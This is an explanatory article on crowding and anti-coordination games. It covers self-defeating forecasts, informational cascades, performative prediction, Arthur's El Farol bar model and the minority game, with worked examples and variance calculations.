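# When adaptive agents act on the same forecast: crowding, herding and coordination failure in multi-agent models

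## Forecasts that change what they forecast

When a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and the road fills up. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give this as an example of a *self-defeating forecast*, one that becomes false because people act on it. Such forecasts occur wherever many people or programs want something that is worth having only if most of the others don't choose it, such as a fast road, an idle server or a profitable trade that few have spotted. Economists have worried about them since the 1920s. Physicists and computer scientists later took up a slightly different question, which is whether agents (the people, firms or programs making the choices) that all learn from the same past will spread out across the options or all choose the same one.

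### The basic terms

In a simple example, the 100 members of a swimming pool decide separately every Thursday whether to go. Going is worth 1 to a member if at most 60 people come and −1 if more do, and staying at home is worth 0. This is a *crowding game*, also called an anti-coordination or congestion game, in which a choice is worth less the more others make it. A member might decide by forecasting attendance from past figures, using a rule such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks". A rule that turns past outcomes into a forecast of the next one is a *predictor*. A member may keep several predictors and act on whichever has done best lately.

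An *equilibrium* is a set of choices, or of choice probabilities, from which no agent gains by changing alone. Any split in which 60 members go to the pool and the other 40 stay at home is an equilibrium. A swimmer who went home would give up a payoff of 1, and a member at home who went would be the 61st and get −1. There are more than 10^28 ways to pick the 60, and nothing in the game distinguishes one from another, so members who are all alike and cannot talk have no obvious way to settle on one.

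Game theorists therefore also look at the *symmetric mixed equilibrium*, in which every agent chooses at random with the same probabilities. An agent will choose at random only if going and staying away are worth the same to her on average. So the chance that at most 59 of the other 99 turn up must be one half, which happens when everyone goes with a probability just above 0.60.

In this equilibrium, going is worth 0 on average, the same as staying at home, so the members together gain nothing from a pool that could give them 60 units a week. This is a *coordination failure*, which is a collective result worse than one the same agents could have reached with the same resources. If each member instead tossed a fair coin to decide whether to go, about 50 would come, the pool would rarely be too full, and the total would average about 48 units a week. But going every week would then be worth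 about 0.96 to any one member, against 0.48 for tossing the coin, and once enough members noticed this and switched, the pool would be overcrowded again.

### Copying and common response

*Crowding* means that more agents take an option than it can serve well. *Herding* means only that many agents make the same choice, whether or not they copy anyone. People tend to attribute crowding to copying, and sometimes they are right.

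*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives a standard example of herding by copying. A hundred people choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. They all know that A has a 51 percent chance of being the better one, and each has also had a private tip, which may be wrong. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers the first person's tip, which cancels her own, so she relies on the 51 percent and also goes to A. She would have gone there whatever her tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position as she was. The same is true of everyone after, and all 100 end up at A, although their pooled tips would have pointed strongly to B.

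Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, named this pattern an *informational cascade*. It begins when a person does best to follow the one before her, whatever her own information. In their simplest model, if the first two people make the same choice, the third ignores her own signal and copies them, as does everyone after her. Even when signals are barely better than guesses, the chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is below one in a thousand. Cascades are often wrong. When signals are right 55 percent of the time, the chance of a wrong cascade is 43 percent, according to Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, while someone deciding alone would be wrong 45 percent of the time. A small piece of public news can reverse a cascade, because the whole crowd is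 acting on what two or three people knew.

In Banerjee's restaurant example, the problem is that people's useful information does not reach others, not that restaurants get worse as they fill. At the pool, members have no private information and do not see one another set off. If 40 people came last week and all 100 members use the predictor "the same as last week", all 100 expect a quiet evening and all 100 come. This is herding by common response, in which agents respond alike to the same information.

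Bikhchandani and Sharma distinguish "intentional" herding, in which investors copy each other, from "spurious" herding, in which they respond separately to the same information. In their example of spurious herding, interest rates rise and many investors sell shares, each for her own good reasons. They consider this outcome efficient, but they exclude cases in which one person's action directly changes another's payoff. In a crowding game, that effect is the source of the problem, so their conclusion about efficiency does not apply.

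Herding and a common reaction to the same information are hard to tell apart from the outside. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2015) complained that researchers had taken clustered trades as evidence of herd behaviour in financial markets, when a common reaction to public announcements would produce the same clusters. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Banerjee shows that a population prone to cascades may be better off if the first few people cannot see each other's choices. That would not help the pool, whose members already choose unseen and instead need some reason to behave differently from one another.

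### Whether a correct forecast exists

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy were impossible. Publishing a forecast changes what people do, and if the forecaster corrects it for their reaction, they react to the corrected forecast, and so on without end. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) answered him for prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon did so for election polls the same year. They asked whether any forecast would still come true after it was published.

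At least one forecast will be correct after people react to it, provided that the outcome stays within bounds and the reaction is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast makes only a small change in the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present the argument as a pencil drawing. In a square, the published forecast runs along the bottom and the resulting attendance up the side, both from 0 to 100, and the diagonal marks where the two are equal. People's reaction is a line drawn from the left edge to the right edge without lifting the pencil. It starts on or above the diagonal, since attendance cannot fall below 0, and ends on or below it, since attendance cannot exceed 100. The line must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the forecast is correct.

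Suppose the pool's 100 members differ in how much crowding they tolerate. Their tolerances are spread evenly from 40 to 80 people, and each member goes if the forecast is below her tolerance. For a forecast F in that range, a fraction (80 − F)/40 of the members go, so attendance is 200 − 2.5F. Everyone goes if the forecast is below 40, and nobody goes if it is above 80. Attendance equals the forecast when 3.5F = 200, or F ≈ 57. If the published forecast is 57, then 57 or 58 people come.

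A higher forecast always keeps more people away from the pool, so the line slopes down and meets the diagonal only once. Where people like company, the line slopes up and may meet the diagonal several times. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) calls people who do the opposite of what they expect from others "hermits" and people who do the same "trackers". Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers.

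Palacio-Vera points out that to apply the theorem, the forecaster must know people's whole reaction to the forecast, including how far they believe her, and that she may never find the right number even though it exists. If 40 of the pool's members, of all tolerances, had stopped coming, the correct forecast would be 48. A forecaster who had not heard about it would publish 57 and see 34 or 35 people. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) showed that under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not even exist in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster draws on a very narrow class of data.

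The reaction to a forecast need not be continuous. If all 100 members have the same tolerance of 60, any forecast below 60 brings all of them and any other forecast brings none, so no forecast is correct. The earlier line was continuous because the members' tolerances were spread out; with identical members, it has a jump. Jumps are also common in practice. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, mention doctors who treat every patient whose predicted risk is above a cutoff. The economist Brian Arthur, in *The El Farol Bar Problem*, concluded from his model of a crowded bar that agents cannot go on sharing one forecast, because their reaction would make it wrong and they would drop it. They would then end up with different forecasts only if they did not all adopt the same replacement.

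Farina and Perdomo get round the jump by choosing the published forecast at random. They call a random mixture of forecasts stable if no fixed forecast would have had a smaller average error on the outcomes the mixture produced. For the usual measures of error, a stable mixture always exists, however abruptly people react. At the pool with identical members, the forecaster could publish 59.9 with probability 0.6 and 60 with probability 0.4. Average attendance would then be 60, near enough the average forecast, and no fixed forecast would have had a noticeably smaller average error. Yet every Thursday the pool would be either packed or deserted. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves more generally that forecasts can pass very demanding tests of calibration (roughly, being right on average) and still explain none of the variation in what happens.

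### Whether anyone finds it

Perdomo also observes that the 1954 theorems proved that a self-consistent forecast exists but left open how to find it. In the earlier example of members with tolerances from 40 to 80, suppose there is no forecaster and everyone predicts that attendance will be the same as last week. The self-consistent forecast is still 57. But if 58 people come one week, 55 come the next, then 62 or 63, then about 44, then about 91. After that, nobody comes, then everybody, and attendance alternates between these limits permanently. Until it reaches them, its gap from 57 changes sign each week and grows by a factor of two and a half, which is the steepness of the members' reaction to the forecast.

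Palacio-Vera finds that, in a model where people revise their expectations after forecast errors, the equilibrium is locally stable when enough of them are hermits. This cannot hold for every way of revising expectations, because all 100 swimmers are hermits and their equilibrium is still unstable.

People have long confused the two questions. The philosopher Roger Buck thought the 1954 theorem was about a series of corrected forecasts that converges on the right value. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) replied in *Reflexive Prediction* that he had misunderstood it. In the pool example, the corrected forecasts move away from 57, even though 57 is correct.

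Computer scientists call the general version of this performative prediction. A developer fits a model to data, people react to the model, the developer refits it to the new data, and the cycle repeats. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a theorem that the gap to a stable model shrinks every round if a certain factor is below 1. The factor is larger when the data respond more strongly to the model, and smaller when the error rises more sharply as the model's setting moves away from the best one. For the pool, with squared error, the factor equals the steepness, 2.5.

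Past 1, a stable forecast may be hard to find by any method. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that even slightly beyond this threshold, finding a stable model can be as hard as finding an equilibrium in an arbitrary game, a problem that probably has no efficient solution. Their result concerns models with many adjustable numbers. The pool has only one, and a forecaster whom everybody believed could find it by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Publishing 60 brings 50 people, so 60 is too high, and publishing 50 brings 75, so 50 is too low. Publishing 55 brings 62 or 63, so the answer lies between 55 and 60. The members cannot do this by themselves, because it works only if they all act on the same trial number. They can still settle if each moves her forecast only part of the way towards the latest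 attendance figure. That fraction is called the learning rate, and it has to be smaller when the reaction is steeper. At the pool, the forecasts approach 57 if members move half the way each week, but they do not settle if members move two thirds of the way.

### How much a shared signal adds to the swings

Attendance can be correct on average and still vary widely from week to week. Attendance at the pool could average 60 because 60 people come every week, or because everybody comes three weeks in five and nobody comes in the other two. The variance of total attendance distinguishes these cases, and it has a simple formula.

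Count a member as 1 if she goes and 0 if she stays, and let each of N members go with probability p. The variance of one member's choice is p(1 − p). The variance of the total is the sum of the N individual variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair of members, and there are N(N − 1) such pairs. If r is the correlation between two members' choices, each covariance is rp(1 − p). Adding up gives

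Variance of the total = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r].

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, derive it in a study of AI agents that draw on a limited supply. (Work on the minority game usually divides this variance by N and calls the result volatility.) For N = 100 and p = 0.6 it gives:

| Correlation r between two members | Variance of attendance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
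| −1/99 (about −0.01) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 24 | 4.9 |
| 0.01 | 48 | 6.9 |
| 0.1 | 262 | 16 |
| 1 | 2,400 | 49 |

A correlation of 0.1 is weak. It would arise if each member followed a shared go-or-stay signal about one week in three, in weeks picked independently of the other members, and otherwise made her own random choice with the same odds. Someone watching two members would hardly notice the correlation, but 100 members make 4,950 pairs, and the standard deviation of attendance more than triples. The bottom row shows the randomised forecast for identical members, where a single coin flip decides for everyone. If each member flipped her own coin with the same odds, average attendance would not change and the standard deviation would be a tenth as large.

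Mori and Johnson infer that correlation raises the risk of overload. Correlation makes overloads larger, but not always more frequent. If the pool has room for 30 and each of 100 people goes with probability p = 0.3, independent choices overfill it on about 45 percent of evenings. Perfectly correlated choices overfill it on only 30 percent, though all 100 people come each time.

The row for r = 0 is a *random-choice benchmark*, the expected result if agents chose independently at random with stated probabilities. The comparison is useless without those probabilities. If each member goes with probability 0.6, more than 60 go on about 46 percent of evenings. With probability 0.5, this falls to about 2 percent, but ten places are unused on average. Mori and Johnson work through the case of three agents sharing one unit. If each agent chooses it with probability one third, average demand matches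 supply, and the supply is overloaded 26 percent of the time. Probability one half overloads it 50 percent of the time, but gives the most winners per round under a scoring rule that also rewards agents for staying away from an overloaded supply. Agents that overloaded the supply 40 percent of the time would therefore do worse than random choice with probability one third, but better than random choice with probability one half.

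A population can also do better than independent choice. The variance reaches zero when r = −1/(N − 1), which for the pool is about −0.01. Drawing 60 names from a hat every Thursday achieves this. Each member still goes with probability 0.6, but once one name is drawn, only 59 places remain for the other 99 members, so each of them is slightly less likely to go. In the records, good coordination would look like almost independent choices with a slight negative correlation. Attendance also stays constant if 60 members always swim and 40 never do, but then 40 people are paying for a pool they never use.

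## The El Farol bar

The swimming-pool problem is a variant of an older one about El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico, that had Irish music on Thursday nights. Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, imagined 100 people who decide separately each week whether to go. They enjoy the evening if fewer than 60 come, and they know only how many came in past weeks. A person goes if she expects fewer than 60 and stays home if she expects more.

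Arthur argued that nobody can deduce their best choice here, because it depends on how the other 99 people make their forecasts, which nobody knows. Economists usually assume that people do deduce their best choice, but Arthur thought that people in this position reason by induction, acting on a rule of thumb that has been working until it fails too often. His computer model follows a crowd of such people from week to week.

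### One week at the bar

Arthur wrote several dozen kinds of predictor, made many copies of each and dealt them out at random, so that each agent held, say, 6, 12 or 23. An agent keeps score of every predictor she holds, including those she is not using, and acts on the most accurate one, which Arthur calls her active predictor. She never receives new ones. Nothing is random after the deal, so the starting figures determine all later attendance.

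His sample history runs 44, 78, 56, 15, 23, 67, 84, 34, 45, 76, 40, 56, 22, 35. For the coming Thursday, the predictors he lists give these forecasts:

| Predictor | Forecast | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Same as last week | 35 | Go |
| Mirror image of last week around 50 | 65 | Stay |
| Always 67 | 67 | Stay |
| Average of the last four weeks | 38 | Go |
| Trend over the last eight weeks | 29 | Go |
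| Same as two weeks before | 22 | Go |
| Same as five weeks before | 76 | Stay |

(Arthur prints 49 for the four-week average, which is really the average of the last eight weeks. An agent would go on either figure.)

Suppose agents judge a predictor by its average miss over the last four weeks. Arthur's own code instead gives errors gradually less weight as they age. Zambrano (2004) obtained that code and analysed it in *The Interplay Between Analytics and Computation in the Study of Congestion Externalities*. Ana holds "same as last week" (average miss 25), "mirror image" (21) and "same as five weeks before" (19). She uses the third because it has the smallest average miss, expects 76 people and stays at home. Ben holds "same as last week" (25), "same as two weeks before" (16) and "always 67" (29). He uses the second, expects 22 people and goes.

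If 64 people turn up, Ben has a bad evening. His active predictor missed by 42 and now ranks behind his other two. "Always 67" is narrowly the best, so he will stay at home next week. Ana keeps her predictor, which missed by only 12. It uses the attendance from five weeks before, which for next week is 40, so she will go. Both will do the opposite of what they did this week, although only Ben has changed his predictor.

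### Arthur's results and the balancing argument

Arthur reported that regular cycles soon disappeared when some predictors could detect them. If several people expect a crowd because there was one three weeks ago, they stay home and the crowd does not form. Average attendance always converged to 60. On average, 40 percent of the active predictors forecast attendance above 60 and 60 percent forecast attendance below it, but the agents and predictors on each side kept changing. Arthur compared this to a forest that keeps its outline while individual trees come and go. He found the same results with other types of predictor and other numbers of predictors per agent.

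Zambrano notes that the average attendance of 60 and the 40/60 split among active predictors are the same result. Each agent goes to the bar when its active predictor forecasts attendance below 60, so attendance equals the number of active predictors with forecasts below 60.

To explain why the split arises, Arthur supposed that 70 percent of active predictors forecast more than 60 for some time. Only 30 people would then come each week. Predictors with forecasts near 30 would prove accurate, so agents would switch to them and attendance would rise. This works even if the initial collection of predictors is unbalanced, as long as it includes forecasts on both sides of the limit. If every predictor always forecast fewer than 60, all 100 people would come every week.

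This argument explains why attendance cannot stay on one side of 60 for long, but not why it should average exactly 60. If attendance alternated between 100 and 0, it would average 50 without ever staying on one side of 60 for more than a week. Arthur thought that an exact mathematical version of the argument would be hard to produce, and in later simulations the average was close to the limit but not equal to it. Luş, Aydın and colleagues, in *El Farol Revisited*, varied the limit and found that average attendance equalled it only when the limit was half the population. Average attendance was below higher limits, such as El Farol's, and above lower ones.

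Average attendance can also settle near 60 without any learning. Challet, Marsili and Ottino, in *Shedding light on El Farol*, imagine drawing predictors at random from all conceivable ones. Such a predictor is equally likely to forecast any number from 0 to 100, so about 60 percent of the time it forecasts fewer than 60 and the agent using it goes to the bar. Agents who learned nothing would therefore bring average attendance to about 60. Arthur's predictors were not drawn evenly in this way, so learning may have helped produce the average in his model. In simulations by Challet and colleagues, agents with slightly biased rules still brought the average to the limit when the rules used only the last few weeks of attendance.

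### Crowded nights and half-empty ones

Challet and colleagues measure the distance between attendance and the bar's limit, because crowded and half-empty nights cancel out in average attendance. This distance is the number of additional people who could have enjoyed the bar when attendance is below the limit, and the number who should have stayed at home when it is above.

Zambrano ran Arthur's code for 10,000 weeks. Attendance had a mean of 59.07, a median of exactly 60 and a standard deviation of 12.8, and the swings did not die down. In the random-choice benchmark, where each agent attends with probability 0.6, the standard deviation is 4.9, so the variance in Zambrano's run is nearly seven times as large. By the formula for correlated choices, an average correlation of about 0.06 between two agents' choices would be enough to produce this variance.

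If the swings are roughly bell-shaped, 70 or more people come on about one night in five, and 50 or fewer on about one night in four. If people chose independently with probability 0.6, crowds this large or this small would each occur on fewer than 3 percent of nights. Attendance misses the limit by about ten people on average in Arthur's model, compared with four under random choice, so his agents waste more than twice as much as agents who ignore the past and randomise with the right odds. However, Arthur's agents fill the bar to the right level on average by studying the past and switching to whatever works, without being told those odds.

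Some of the waste follows a pattern that an outsider could have used. Zambrano found that attendance crossed its median 7,901 times in 10,000 weeks, whereas the same figures in random order would have crossed it about 5,000 times. Crowded and uncrowded weeks therefore usually alternated. An extra visitor who went after each crowded week and stayed away after each uncrowded one would have been right almost four times in five.

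This irregular two-week cycle fits poorly with Arthur's finding that cycles disappear. Atilgan and Atilgan, in *Algorithm stickiness and the memory extent delimit the rationality of El Farol*, also found signs that cycles survive. When their agents chose predictors by cumulative success, 90 percent of the predictors in use repeated the attendance figure from some earlier week. Such predictors should not do so well unless attendance partly repeats itself.

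The scoring method may be one reason the agents don't exploit the pattern. Arthur's agents rank predictors by the size of their errors, although an agent only needs to know whether attendance will be above or below 60. In an example from Challet and colleagues, 59 people come to the bar. A forecast of 61 is off by only 2 but wrongly keeps the agent at home, while a forecast of 5 is off by 54 but correctly sends her to the bar.

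### Whether anyone could forecast correctly

Arthur argued that past attendance at the bar is compatible with many reasonable forecasting models, so an agent cannot deduce which ones the others are using. He also argued that a forecast agents share becomes wrong when they act on it. From these two claims he concluded that no correct forecasting model exists.

Zambrano agrees for forecasts that consist of a single number. He rewrites the bar as a game in which each player names a number and is penalized by how far it is from the count of other players who named a number below 60. If every player settles on a definite number, they all name the same one because they all face the same attendance. As with the pool members with identical tolerances, no single forecast is then correct, so the game has no equilibrium without randomness.

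The game does have equilibria in which players randomise. A player minimises her average error by forecasting the median, the figure that attendance is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. If attendance were below the limit more than half the time, everyone would forecast a low number and go, and attendance would never be below the limit. The same reasoning rules out attendance above the limit more than half the time. The median must therefore lie at the limit, and Zambrano proves that the mean is then within one person of it. In such an equilibrium, all the players can share a correct forecast if it gives probabilities rather than a single number. Arthur had already noticed that forecasting above 60 with probability 0.4 and below it with probability 0.6 is an equilibrium, but he was puzzled by how his agents came anywhere near it.

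Zambrano argues that the agents are in effect following a standard learning rule called *exponentially weighted fictitious play*. A player using this rule treats past frequencies as probabilities, gives recent weeks more weight and chooses the action with the best expected result. He uses known results about such rules to show that the long-run record of attendance approaches the set of equilibria. This accounts for the median of 60 and the mean of 59.07 in his run.

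The resemblance does not extend to the size of the swings. If 100 people randomise independently, the standard deviation of attendance cannot exceed 5, whatever probabilities they use, but the simulated figure is 12.8. Independent choices would not alternate from week to week either. Zambrano also cautions that the agents have not learned to predict one another or the course of attendance, that their beliefs do not settle down, and that they do not end up randomising. He reports a similar outcome from Leady's (2002) experiments with human players, where attendance averaged about 60 percent but play did not approach any equilibrium.

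Böhm (2015), in *The El Farol Problem Revisited*, argues that the agents fail because they search the wrong class of predictors. Attendance on a given Thursday depends only on people's forecasts for that Thursday. Past attendance matters only because people use it in their predictors, so an agent who looks for patterns in it is studying the effects of other agents doing the same. The predictor she needs is a constant equal to the attendance at which a person is indifferent between going and staying home.

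If everyone forecasts an attendance of 60, going and staying home are both consistent with that forecast, so any group can go, including one whose size is within one person of 60. If people also choose at random, with probabilities of going that average 0.6, a constant forecast of 60 is right on average. The random-choice benchmark is the case in which everyone has the same probability.

This solution is fragile. All 100 people must hold exactly the same forecast, because a slightly lower one sends all of them to the bar. An indifferent person also has no reason to go with probability 0.6 rather than 0.5 or 1. Böhm acknowledges that deciding who goes remains a coordination problem. He adds that the constant is hard to learn, because past attendance mainly reflects which predictors people have been using. A constant forecast can also be correct but useless. If people would rather stay at home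 than sit in the bar alone, the forecast that nobody will come keeps everyone at home and so is correct every week. In Böhm's model, it is normally the only perfectly accurate forecast.

Arthur's claim is therefore too strong. A shared forecast can be correct if it gives odds, or if it leaves people indifferent and they choose at random. But he is right that an agent who knows only the past figures cannot deduce which forecast the others will adopt. *The Costs of Miscoordination*, Kets's introduction to Arthur's paper, concludes that any stationary state would need lasting differences between people. Böhm's model is an exception, because chance separates identical people anew each week. Arthur later wrote that he had devised the bar as a "toy problem" to illustrate indeterminacy in economics, and that solutions were not quite what he had intended.

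### Agents that evolve their predictors

Arthur anticipated the objection that his agents used only crude rules. He suggested testing more sophisticated rules with genetic programming, in which a computer evolves new rules from old ones, and said he would be surprised if the results changed qualitatively.

In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality Reconsidered*, Fogel, Chellapilla and Angeline (1999) ran a test of this kind with a simpler form of evolution. Each of their 100 agents had ten predictors. Each predictor took a weighted sum of attendance over the last one to ten weeks, added a constant, rounded the absolute value of the result and capped the forecast at 100.

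Before every Thursday, each agent put her predictors through ten generations of evolution. In each generation, every predictor produced one offspring, which had slightly different weights and might also look back one week more or less than its parent. The agent scored all 20 predictors by the sum of their squared errors over the last 12 weeks and kept the best ten. After the tenth generation, she acted on the best predictor's forecast. Fogel and colleagues ran 300 trials of 982 weeks, each starting from 12 made-up weeks with attendance close to 60.

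After about 100 weeks, attendance settled into a steady statistical pattern with a mean of 56.3, which later authors often round to 56. The standard deviation was 17.6 in a typical trial. The paper also gives a figure of 1.05, but that is the standard deviation of the average across all 300 trials, in which the swings of individual trials mostly cancel out. Attendance did not converge to the limit in any trial, and statistical tests detected no cycles or trends. Fogel and colleagues concluded that the system has no tendency towards equilibrium, that its mean does not describe it usefully, and that models of this kind which predict stability are suspect.

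They contrast this with the stability they see in Arthur's results. But Arthur claimed only that average attendance was stable, and Zambrano's run shows that attendance itself keeps fluctuating. Both models therefore produce swings, though these appear to be larger with evolution. Their variance is about 13 times that of independent choice at probability 0.6, compared with nearly seven times in the run of Arthur's code.

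The lower mean may have little to do with evolution. In *The El Farol Bar Problem and Computational Effort*, Rand and Stonedahl built a similar model and varied the number of generations per week from 0 to 20. With ten generations, average attendance was 56.5, close to the earlier result. With none, when each agent simply chose among ten fixed predictors, it was 57.7, so about two thirds of the shortfall from 60 was present without evolution. The form of the predictors may be responsible. Challet and colleagues point out that when a predictor's weights do not add up to 1, its forecasts can be systematically too high or too low.

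In Rand and Stonedahl's model, attendance swung more widely as the number of generations of evolution rose, and fewer people enjoyed themselves each week. The model counts everyone present on an uncrowded night as enjoying themselves, and nobody on a crowded one. Rand and Stonedahl suggest that agents who search harder through the same few weeks of data end up with similar predictors and so make the same choice, but they did not measure how similar the predictors became.

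Another test, *Gossip, Sexual Recombination and the El Farol bar* (Edmonds, 1999), came closer to Arthur's proposal. It used genetic programming and also let the agents communicate. In the run Edmonds describes in detail, the agents ended up in very different roles, which can also happen with simpler learners that repeat whatever has worked. According to Zambrano, attendance in closely related simulations by Edmonds still moved around 60, seemingly at random. Arthur was thus largely right that attendance would keep swinging around a fairly steady average even with cleverer predictors, but he did not foresee that such predictors might make the swings larger.

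### If everyone holds the same predictors

Arthur left readers to consider what would happen if all the agents shared one set of predictors. If they also score the predictors in the same way, the same one ranks highest for every agent, and the bar is either full or empty.

Suppose all 100 agents hold Ana's three predictors and "same as two weeks before", and judge them as Ana and Ben did. Given Arthur's sample history, "same as two weeks before" has the best record. It forecasts 22, so all 100 agents come. "Same as five weeks before" then has the best record and forecasts 40, so all 100 come again. The next week it forecasts 56, and all 100 come a third time. "Same as last week" has now been exactly right two weeks in a row and has the best record. It forecasts 100, so nobody comes. The following week everyone returns. Learning from their mistakes does not help the agents, because they all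 learn the same thing at the same time.

Arthur's agents escaped this because the random deal gave them different sets. Johnson, Hart and Hui, in *Crowd effects and volatility in a competitive market*, worked out how much the overlap between sets matters. Let each agent hold a fraction q of all the predictors in the pool. A fraction q of the agents then hold the predictor that is currently best, and all of them use it. Of the remaining agents, a fraction q hold the next best and use that, and so on down the list. The number of agents using the predictor in place k is

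N q (1 − q)^(k − 1).

Each of these groups goes or stays as one. Squaring the groups' shares of the population and adding them up gives the chance that two agents are using the same predictor, which is q/(2 − q). If agents with different predictors choose independently of one another, this chance is also the correlation r in the formula for the variance of attendance. For 100 agents who each go 60 percent of the time, and a pool of 60 predictors, the results are:

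| Predictors per agent | Chance that two agents use the same one | Standard deviation of attendance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.05 | 12 |
| 12 | 0.11 | 17 |
| 23 | 0.24 | 24 |
| 60 | 1 | 49 |

When each agent has six predictors, the standard deviation is already two and a half times that of independent choice, and in the same range as the 12.8 in Zambrano's run. Johnson, Hart and Hui found that their group calculation matched simulations of the bar well, while independent random choice fit them poorly.

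The calculation leaves out the benefit of having some choice. An agent with only one predictor must keep using it, however badly it performs. In *Volatility and Agent Adaptability in a Self-Organizing Market*, Johnson, Jarvis and colleagues gave 100 agents different numbers of predictors from a pool of 45 and found the smallest swings in attendance at about four each. Adding more predictors beyond that made the agents more alike. As their sets approached the full pool, attendance tended to cluster above and below 60 instead of at it. Enlarging the pool while keeping the number of predictors per agent fixed reduced the swings, up to a point.

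Agents can share every predictor and still spread out if they choose among them differently. In the simulations by Luş and colleagues, every agent could use the whole pool, which held 76 predictors in the main version. An agent kept her predictor while it led to the right decision and otherwise picked another at random. Because agents picked separately, they did not all move to the same predictor. Atilgan and Atilgan, who also gave every agent the whole pool, compared this method with two others in which agents chose predictors based on how well each would have done. Average attendance approached 60 with random replacement as the agents' memories grew longer, but levelled off below 60 with the other two methods.

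Random replacement needs a large enough pool of predictors. When Luş and colleagues made the pool small relative to the population, large groups used the same predictor and attendance swung more widely. With only one predictor, everyone must use it, and they put the variance at N²/4, which for 100 people is a standard deviation of 50.

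## The minority game

El Farol is hard to analyse because Arthur never fixed the full set of predictors that people could hold, and because a limit of 60 makes going to the bar different from staying at home. In *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (1997), the physicists Challet and Zhang replaced the bar with two identical options and rewarded whoever chose the less popular one. Neither option has a built-in advantage, so each attracts half the agents on average, and the remaining question is how far the split strays from half. In *Statistical mechanics of competitive resource allocation using agent-based models*, Chakraborti, Challet and colleagues describe this as a shift from average attendance, Arthur's main concern, to efficiency.

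### The rules

In each round of the *minority game*, an odd number N of agents simultaneously choose side A or side B, without communicating. Since N is odd, one side always has fewer agents, and each agent on that side gets a point. Everyone then learns which side won, but not by how much. Agents base their next choice only on the sequence of the last m winning sides, called a *history*. There are 2^m possible histories.

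A predictor is a lookup table that assigns a side to every history (physicists usually call it a strategy). With m = 2 there are four histories and therefore 2^4 = 16 different tables, and with m = 5 there are more than four billion. Before the first round, each agent draws S tables at random and keeps them for the whole game. Every table has a *virtual score*, which rises by one whenever the table gives the winning side, whether or not its owner was using it. Each agent follows her highest-scoring table and breaks ties with a coin toss. To start the game, the experimenter makes up the first m winners.

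At most (N − 1)/2 agents can win. Any split that achieves this is an equilibrium, because a loser who switched sides would make her new side the majority. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, every agent tosses a fair coin, which is also the usual random-choice benchmark.

### Three rounds by hand

Suppose five agents each hold two tables and look at the last two winners. The four letters of each table give the choice for the histories AA, AB, BA and BB, in that order. The second letter of a history is the more recent winner.

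| Agent | First table | Second table | Round 1 (history AA) | Round 2 (history AA) | Round 3 (history AB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AABA | BBAA | A | A | A |
| 2 | BBAB | ABBA | B | A | B |
| 3 | BABB | ABAB | B | A | A |
| 4 | AAAB | ABBB | A | A | A |
| 5 | BBBA | BAAB | B | B | B |
| Winning side | | | A | B | B |

The made-up starting history is AA. All scores are zero, so each agent tosses a coin to choose which table to use. Suppose they all end up with their first table. Agents 1 and 4 choose A and win. Every table that prescribes A after AA now gets a point, including the unused second tables of agents 2 and 3.

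The last two winners are again AA. Agents 1, 2 and 3 each have one table with a point and one without, and the table with the point gives A. Both of agent 4's tables give A, and both of agent 5's give B. Four agents choose A, so agent 5 wins alone. Every table that gives B after AA gets a point, so all ten tables now have one point each.

The history is now AB, and coin tosses again determine which tables the agents use. If the tosses select the first tables, agents 2 and 5 win on side B. If nothing else has separated the scores by the next time AB comes up, all five agents will choose B and nobody will win.

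Agents 2 and 3 lost the first two rounds because each started using a table just after it had worked and just before it stopped working. Neither had copied anyone. They held different tables, but the same result added a point to one of each agent's tables, and those two tables prescribed the same side.

### The volatility curve

Let D be the number of agents on side A minus the number on side B, so that D was 3 in the second round above. The number of winners is (N − |D|)/2. The average of D² over many rounds is written σ², and σ²/N is the volatility. An agent that tosses a coin is equally likely to add +1 or −1 to D and so contributes 1 to the variance, which gives a volatility of exactly 1 when all agents toss coins. (When one agent changes sides, D changes by two, so σ² is four times the variance of a head count like those for the pool and the bar.) When 101 agents toss coins, |D| averages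 about 8, and on average between 46 and 47 agents win per round, out of a possible 50.

Savit, Manuca and Riolo, in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, measured the swings for 101 agents with two tables each. They ran 32 games of 10,000 rounds for each history length m. When m was small, the swings were much larger than under coin tossing and varied considerably between games, depending on which tables the agents had drawn. As m increased, the swings fell below the coin-tossing level and reached a minimum at m = 6. At larger m they grew again and approached the coin-tossing level from below.

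Savit and colleagues then varied the number of agents from 11 to 1,001. Volatility turned out to depend on N and m almost entirely through one ratio,

α = 2^m / N,

which is the number of possible histories per agent. They put the minimum at α of about 0.5. Later calculations for a very large population, which Yeung and Zhang (2008), in *Minority Games*, review, put it at 0.3374 when S = 2, or roughly one history for every three agents. With 101 agents this value falls between m = 5, where α is 0.32, and m = 6, where it is 0.63.

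The minimum separates two *phases* of behaviour. Below it, in the *crowded phase*, the standard deviation of D grows in proportion to N when m is fixed, so the share of winning places that is wasted stays the same as the population grows. Above it, the standard deviation grows only as the square root of N, as it does for coin tossers, so the wasted share shrinks.

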